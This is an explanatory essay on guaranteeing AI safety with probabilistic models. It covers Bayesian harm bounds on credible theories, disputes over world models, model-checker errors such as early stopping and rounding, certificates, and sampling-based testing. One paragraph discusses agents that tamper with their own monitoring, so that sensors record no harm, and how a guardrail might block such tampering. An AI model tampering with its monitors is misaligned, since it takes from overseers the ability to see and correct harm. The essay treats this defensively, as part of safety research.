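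Averaging the theories' harm probabilities after 300 steps gives 0.0024, which is within the bound of 0.003. But if the third theory is true, the real probability is more than twice the average. Bengio and colleagues compare this to a committee in which one member is right, but nobody knows which. The others can outvote that member, but acting on the most pessimistic credible member's estimate cannot understate the risk, as long as the member who is right counts as credible.

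In the main result, a theory is credible if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all the more probable ones. If α is smaller than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory remains credible at all times. The largest harm probability that any credible theory assigns is then an upper bound on the true harm probability.

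The proof uses the fact that, under Bayesian updating, the expected value of 1 divided by the true theory's posterior never rises when that theory generates the data. The chance that this quantity ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is therefore at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior. A posterior that high is always enough to keep a theory on the list.

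For the equipment, the prior is 1/3 and δ = 0.05, so α has to be below 0.0167, and we can use 0.016. After 300 steps, the third theory is still on the list, the bound is 0.0058, and the equipment fails. After 1,500 steps, the third theory's posterior is 0.009, so it drops off the list. The bound is then 0.0029, and the equipment passes.

This result does not require independent data. For independent data, Bengio and colleagues give a simpler rule, which picks the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and harm probability. They prove that this theory's harm probability is an upper bound on the true one once there are enough data, but they do not establish how much is enough. After 300 steps, the rule picks the middle theory, whose harm probability would be too low if the third theory were true.

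Both results assume that the true theory is on the original list. If the real chance of degrading is 0.013, none of the three theories is true. The posterior eventually settles on 0.01, the closest fit, and the bound of 0.0029 is below the real harm probability of 0.0038. A longer list reduces this problem, but it gives each theory a smaller prior, so α must be smaller and the list of credible theories grows.

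This can make the method far too cautious, as the paper's experiment shows. An agent repeatedly chose among ten actions with unknown average rewards, and the episode ended in an "explosion" if a reward exceeded a limit. A guardrail blocked every action whose estimated chance of an explosion was above a threshold. With α close to 0, it blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely exploded but earned little. With α close to 1, it blocked little, and explosions were frequent. If the experiment's 1,024 theories are equally likely, a 95 per cent guarantee requires α below 0.00005, which makes the guardrail overcautious.

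With a threshold of 0.1, even a guardrail that used the true theory's probabilities often let the agent explode because, as with the shields discussed earlier, a limit on each action's risk doesn't limit the risk of the whole run.

The method can help guard against agents that might tamper with their own monitoring. One theory may define harm by what happens, and another by what the sensors record. Both make the same predictions until the recording fails, so data collected before then cannot distinguish them. If α is small enough, both theories very probably stay on the list until then, and the guardrail can block a first act of tampering if tampering is harm under the true theory. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to compute such posteriors for realistic theories, and how to stop an agent from exploiting errors in a neural network that approximates them.

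### The dispute over world models

Ranges and posteriors both start from a list that someone has to write. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that nobody can write that list for the most serious AI threats, because a proof applies to a system of symbols, not to the world. Engineers formally verified that bugs in the onboard software would not make the Perseverance Mars lander's computer fail, but they did not prove that the lander would land safely. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk in a Mars mission, so even perfect software would leave most of the risk.

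Living things are even harder to model. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus harms people would require precisely simulating a human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one minimal cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. We also lack the data needed to start such a simulation. Mapping a millionth of one human brain took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

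Zac Hatfield-Dodds puts the objection more briefly in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*: "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit." The developer now has to show that the world model matches reality, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather study the threats directly.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the position paper's co-authors, argues that a model can be right without being exact. A claim that a temperature stays below 50 degrees can be true even if nobody can predict the temperature. For the virus, the reply proposes checking every viral protein against every protein on the surface of human cells, to see whether any pair could let the virus in. If none can, the virus cannot infect anyone, and showing this doesn't require simulating a body. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, because it errs on the side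 of safety.

This answers Dickson's demand for precision, because a harm threshold needs only an upper limit, and limits are often much easier to establish than predictions. But the virus example covers only one route to harm. Dickson also mentions DNA inserted directly into human cells with gene-editing tools, which a test for viral entry would miss. As with the equipment, leaving out a route matters more than estimating the known ones imprecisely.

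The reply also relies on monitoring. If observations depart from the model, the system hands control to a more cautious backup. The guarantee depends on the model being right, and monitoring tests whether it is, so monitoring is useful even with a guarantee, contrary to the objection in a critical comment on the reply. Suppose the model is wrong with probability one in a million per step, and the monitor and backup prevent harm after 99 per cent of departures. Over a million steps, the allowance for model error falls from 0.63 to 0.0063. However, the monitor has to detect the departure before the harm occurs, so it cannot prevent harm when an error leads to it in a single step.

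The two sides partly agree about open-ended AI. The co-author writes that the approach suits fields with solid science and no chaotic dynamics, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but is not promising for chatbots or for problems that depend on what individual people do. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that hand-written models may not be accurate enough for systems that deal directly with human users or the world economy. In such cases, they suggest learning the model from data or listing possible human behaviours without assigning them probabilities.

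Neither suggestion makes a harm bound workable for a chatbot. If the model allows every possible human reaction, some user can turn almost any answer into harm, and the maximum harm probability is close to 1. If the developer rules out unlikely reactions, their probability becomes part of ε. Over a million conversations, ε would have to be below one in a billion to keep the allowance under 0.001, and no existing data on human behaviour could support that. Engineers do at least know how to argue for a small ε when an AI controls a valve through a filter that accepts four commands. The dispute is therefore mostly about how much of the important work AI does will resemble controlling the valve. AI systems have become far better at formal proof since these pieces appeared, but a proof that a model meets a bound is not evidence that the model's probabilities are right.

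The harm label is a separate problem because the Tε limit assumes that the model and reality agree on which states are harmful. Dickson gives the example of misinformation, where an authentic photograph can mislead people when shown out of context. The co-author replies that a specification can define a cautious safe region for one setting without capturing everything people value. That works for a grid, where engineers can list the safe voltages. But the harm from a photograph depends on who sees it and what they already believe, so a label based on the image alone either misses the harm or bans the photograph everywhere.

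## Whether the checker's answer can be trusted

A model checker can compute the wrong harm probability even if every probability and harm label in the model is right. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, list four possible causes: programming mistakes, algorithms that don't guarantee their results, rounding errors, and faults in outside software that the checker uses. A formula with a step bound largely avoids the second cause.

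### Why a horizon makes the answer more reliable

For F≤T harm, the backward recursion ends after T passes, and the result is exact apart from rounding. F harm has no time bound to fix the number of passes, so the usual method, value iteration, repeats the same recursion until a pass changes the values by less than some tolerance. The values may still not be close to the right answer when it stops.

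Suppose that at each step a machine does harm with probability one in ten million and retires safely with the same probability. The two outcomes are equally likely to come first, so the probability of ever reaching harm is 0.5. The first pass of value iteration raises the estimate from 0 to 0.0000001. With a tolerance of 0.000001, the program stops there because the estimate changed by less than that. If the tolerance is relative to the current estimate, the program stops after about 910,000 passes with an estimate of 0.083 and wrongly reports that the machine meets an upper bound of 0.1.

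Haddad and Monmege (2016), in *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs*, produced this failure in PRISM. In their model, ten heads in a row lead to the target, ten tails in a row lead to a dead end, and breaking a streak sends the run back to the start. The correct probability of reaching the target is again 0.5. PRISM returned 0.000977 after 10 passes with an absolute tolerance of 0.001, and 0.198 after 780 passes with a relative tolerance of the same size. It reported convergence both times. On a 41-state model of the same kind, the model checker MRMC returned 0, according to *Interval Iteration for Markov Decision Processes*.

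Haddad and Monmege also prove that the estimate after n passes is exactly the probability of reaching the target within n steps. A program that stops early, after n passes, has therefore computed the correct probability for a horizon of n steps, although nobody chose that horizon.

This problem does not affect the equipment example, even without a horizon. Eventual harm to the equipment is certain, and checkers usually find probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 beforehand by looking only at which transitions are possible.

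### Interval iteration

Haddad and Monmege's remedy, interval iteration, runs the recursion twice side by side. One calculation produces lower bounds by starting from 0 in every state except harm, and the other produces upper bounds by starting from 1 in every state except those where the run has ended safely. The true probability lies between the two bounds, and the program stops when they are close enough. On the coin-tossing model, interval iteration needed 10,548 passes to narrow the range to 0.4995–0.5005.

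On an MDP, the upper bound can get stuck. Suppose an agent can either wait or take an action that does harm with probability 0.1 and otherwise ends the run safely. The maximum harm probability is 0.1. But the upper bound starts at 1, and because waiting leads back to the same state, taking the maximum over actions keeps it at 1. Interval iteration therefore begins by merging each group of states in which a policy can stay indefinitely and removing the actions that never leave the group.

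Getting the guarantee can take a long time. For the machine that may retire, narrowing the interval to a width of 0.000001 takes about 69 million passes. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) describes a model on which interval iteration needed roughly 300,000 passes in both PRISM and Storm, and proposes an alternative method.

If the interval contains the bound p, the checker should narrow it further or report that the verdict is unknown. Hartmanns (2021), in *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic*, found that the checkers PRISM, Storm and mcsta apparently did neither.

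### When rounding matters

Most checkers store numbers in double precision, which keeps about 16 significant digits. The recursion only adds and multiplies numbers that are never negative, so relative errors build up slowly. In the equipment example, each pass adds a relative error of at most about 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁶. The harm probability is still correct to about eleven digits after 10,000 passes, and to about seven digits after the 88 million passes needed to cover a year for the fast agent described earlier.

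Calculations at lower precision can fail much sooner. Hartmanns describes a Patriot missile battery in Saudi Arabia that measured time by multiplying its clock reading by a rounded value of one-tenth. After 100 hours of operation, the rounding error was large enough to misplace an incoming missile by more than half a kilometre. The battery failed to intercept it, and 28 people died.

A developer checking a harm bound as small as 10⁻¹² should compute the harm probability directly instead of subtracting a safety probability from 1. Double precision can store a harm probability of 10⁻¹⁷ accurately, but it rounds the matching safety probability, 1 − 10⁻¹⁷, to exactly 1. Over 10,000 steps, the error in a safety probability close to 1 can reach about 4 × 10⁻¹², which is larger than the bound.

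Rounding can also reverse a verdict when the true probability is very close to the bound. Hartmanns tested a model with a true probability of 0.5 + 10⁻¹⁸ against a bound of 0.5. The formula is false, but PRISM and Storm both returned true by default. Storm's `--sound` option did not change the result, and PRISM's interval iteration gave the wrong verdict at tolerances of 10⁻¹² or smaller. Every run in this model ends within three steps, so adding a horizon would not help.

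A discrepancy of 10⁻¹⁸ is negligible by itself, but nesting can magnify it. Suppose every run visits a state from which the next step leads to one harm state with probability 0.1, to another with probability 0.2, and otherwise to a safe state. The total risk is exactly 0.3, so the state does not satisfy P>0.3 [ F≤1 harm ]. But in double precision, 0.1 + 0.2 is slightly more than 0.3. A checker that compares this sum directly with 0.3 would count the state as risky, and would report the probability of entering a risky state as 1 instead of 0.3.

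Exact arithmetic avoids rounding by storing every number as a fraction. Hartmanns got the right verdict with Storm's `--exact` option, or the equivalent in PRISM. But the fractions get longer as the horizon grows. Under "fast, continue", each extra step can add two decimal places to the harm probability, so a horizon of 10,000 steps may require 20,000 digits per state. Hartmanns notes that exact methods work only for relatively small models.

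Controlling the direction of rounding solves the problem with less computation. Hartmanns changed interval iteration in mcsta so that the processor always rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. The interval may become slightly wider, but it still contains the true probability. The same method works for a step-bounded formula, where rounding up in every pass gives an upper bound on the probability of harm.

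### Proofs about the program and certificates for its answers

The published description of a sound method can still contain mistakes. In *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) point out that the published pseudocode for sound value iteration has an omission that affects only one of 78 models in a standard benchmark set. They used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to prove that their own version of interval iteration, including its rounding, always returns valid bounds. On 49 benchmark problems, it was about as fast as unverified versions.

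The proof doesn't yet cover the checker code that reads the model, simplifies it and converts its probabilities. It also doesn't guarantee that the rounded bounds will meet, although they did in every test.

Chatterjee and colleagues check the model checker's answer rather than its code. Their version of Storm produces a certificate, a set of numbers that a much simpler program can verify. For an upper bound on the probability of harm, the certificate gives each state s a number x(s) between 0 and 1, with x = 1 for harm states. It is valid if, for every action in every other state s, the expected value of x at the next state is at most x(s).

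The backward recursion then starts at or below x and can never rise above it, by the same kind of induction as for the bound over all policies.

Suppose a repair returns degraded equipment to normal with probability 0.9, leaves it degraded with probability 0.09 and causes harm with probability 0.01. The process ends when it reaches normal or harm. A certificate for the bound 0.011 sets x to 0 for normal, 0.011 for degraded and 1 for harm. The average of x after a repair is 0.9 × 0 + 0.09 × 0.011 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099, which is below 0.011, so the certificate is valid. If a faulty checker claimed a bound of 0.0109, the average would be 0.010981, which is above 0.0109, so the certificate would fail.

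Chatterjee and colleagues proved their certificate rules correct in Isabelle/HOL and used it to generate a checking program that works with exact fractions. They certified about nine in ten of their benchmark problems, though models with more than ten million states usually exceeded the time limit. Rounding errors often made certificates from ordinary interval iteration invalid. Checking the certificates also exposed bugs in the new Storm code. As in Kohlen and colleagues' work, the step that builds the MDP from the modelling language remains unverified.

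These certificates cover the probability of ever reaching a target and expected rewards, but not step-bounded formulas. An upper bound on the probability of ever reaching harm also holds for every finite horizon, but for the equipment that bound is 1. Adding a step counter to the state turns the step-bounded question into an unbounded one, but the certificate would then contain a value for every combination of state and remaining steps. Checking it would take about as much work as repeating the recursion, so it is simpler to run the recursion again in a second, independently written program.

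A step-bounded formula sometimes has a shorter certificate. It consists of a number v(s) of at least 0 for each state, with v = 1 for harm, and a constant c such that the average v never rises by more than c in one step, whatever the state or action. The probability of harm within T steps is then at most v(start) + cT, because the average v after T steps is at least the probability of being in harm.

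For "cautious, repair", the values v = 0 for normal, v = 0.011 for degraded and c = 0.000011 satisfy these conditions. They show that the probability of harm within 1,000 steps is at most 0.011, which is very close to the true value, and anyone can check them by hand.

### Sampling runs instead of computing

Statistical model checking estimates the harm probability by simulation. The program generates N independent runs of T steps under a fixed policy and counts how many reach harm. By Hoeffding's inequality, the observed fraction is within ε of the true probability, with confidence 1 − δ, if

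N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Estimating a probability to within 0.001 with 99 per cent confidence takes about 2.6 million sampled runs. Reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many. The number of runs needed doesn't depend on the number of states, so sampling can handle models far too large for the recursion.

Sampling takes many runs when the probability is close to the bound. Under "fast, continue", harm within three steps has probability 0.00289, just below a bound of 0.003. Distinguishing the two with 99 per cent confidence takes about 220 million runs by Hoeffding's formula, whereas the recursion needs three passes. The formula gives more runs than this case needs because it must also cover probabilities near 0.5, where sampling error is largest. A calculation based on the binomial distribution gives about 1.6 million.

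The usual evidence that harm is very rare is a long series of harmless runs. If the true probability of harm in each run is at least p, the chance of N harmless runs is at most (1 − p)^N. This falls to 5 per cent when N is about 3/p, so showing with 95 per cent confidence that the probability is below one in a million requires about 3 million harmless runs. If each run is a one-minute session with an AI agent, that is nearly six years of running time. If one run is harmful, the total required rises to about 4.7 million runs.

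If an autonomous vehicle drives a million miles without a test driver intervening, the test supports, at 95 per cent confidence, only a failure rate below about one in 334,000 miles. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the rate is probably below one in a million miles, but a vehicle with exactly that rate would complete the test without a failure 37 per cent of the time.

At 95 per cent confidence, a system whose harm probability is just above one in a million still has almost a 5 per cent chance of passing, which is large compared with the harm bound. Reducing that chance to one in a million takes about 13.8 million harmless runs, less than five times the number needed for 95 per cent confidence. The tester also has to fix the number of runs in advance or use a method designed for early stopping, because stopping whenever the results look good invalidates the calculation.

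### Rare-event methods

Importance sampling makes harm more common in the simulation and then corrects for the change. Under "cautious, repair", the only two-step route to harm has probability 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001. If the simulator raises both probabilities to 0.5, a quarter of runs reach harm. Each of those runs is counted as 0.00001/0.25 = 0.00004 of a run, so the average over all runs is 0.00001, the true probability.

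This correction requires the original transition probabilities, so it doesn't work on a system that a tester can only observe. The altered simulation also has to keep every important route to harm reasonably likely. If it makes one of them much rarer, most estimates will be too low, and they may agree closely enough to seem reliable.

Importance splitting leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Whenever a run gets closer to harm, the simulator makes several copies and continues each one, then adjusts the final count to account for the copying. This requires a useful measure of closeness to harm and the ability to restart a run from a saved state. It works well when harm develops in stages, such as when equipment degrades before it fails, but not when a single unlikely event leads straight from normal operation to harm.

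### Why sampling suits one policy and not all of them

A simulator can't generate a run of an MDP until a policy has settled every choice, and the results then apply only to that policy. Choosing actions at random doesn't solve this, as the coin-tossing agent in the equipment example showed. The harm probability under random choices can be much further below the maximum than it was in that example. Suppose harm is certain after one particular sequence of 40 choices between two actions, and impossible otherwise. The maximum harm probability is 1, but an agent that tosses a coin for each choice produces that sequence only about once in a trillion runs.

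A tester can train an agent to look for harmful behaviour, which is far more effective than random choice. If the agent finds a policy that clearly exceeds the bound, that is strong evidence that the formula is false. If it finds none, one may still exist. The backward recursion with a maximum would not miss such a policy.

### How the answers fit the verifier levels

Dalrymple and colleagues' scale for verifiers distinguishes between methods that are right only in the limit (level 6), methods with a known error after a finite time (level 8) and sound bounds on the probability of failure (level 9). They don't place individual model-checking algorithms on the scale, but the approximate matches are:

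| Method | Guarantee for the model | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|
| Value iteration without a horizon | approaches the right answer, with unknown error when it stops | 6 |
| Sampling under a fixed policy | error at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ | 8 |
| T passes in double precision | exact apart from a small rounding error | 9, if the bound includes that error |
| Interval iteration with directed rounding | true probability lies within the interval | 9 |
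| Exact arithmetic | exact probability | 9 |

The match between sampling and Level 8 is the loosest, because Level 8 also includes a deliberate search for failures that uses the system's internal states, while plain sampling only shows what happens under the chosen policy.

Level 10 requires a proof short enough for people to read and check. The certificate for "cautious, repair" qualifies, but one with a million entries does not. Dalrymple and colleagues consider level 9 sufficient for formal proofs, because people need to understand only the proof-checking program, which can be a few hundred lines long.
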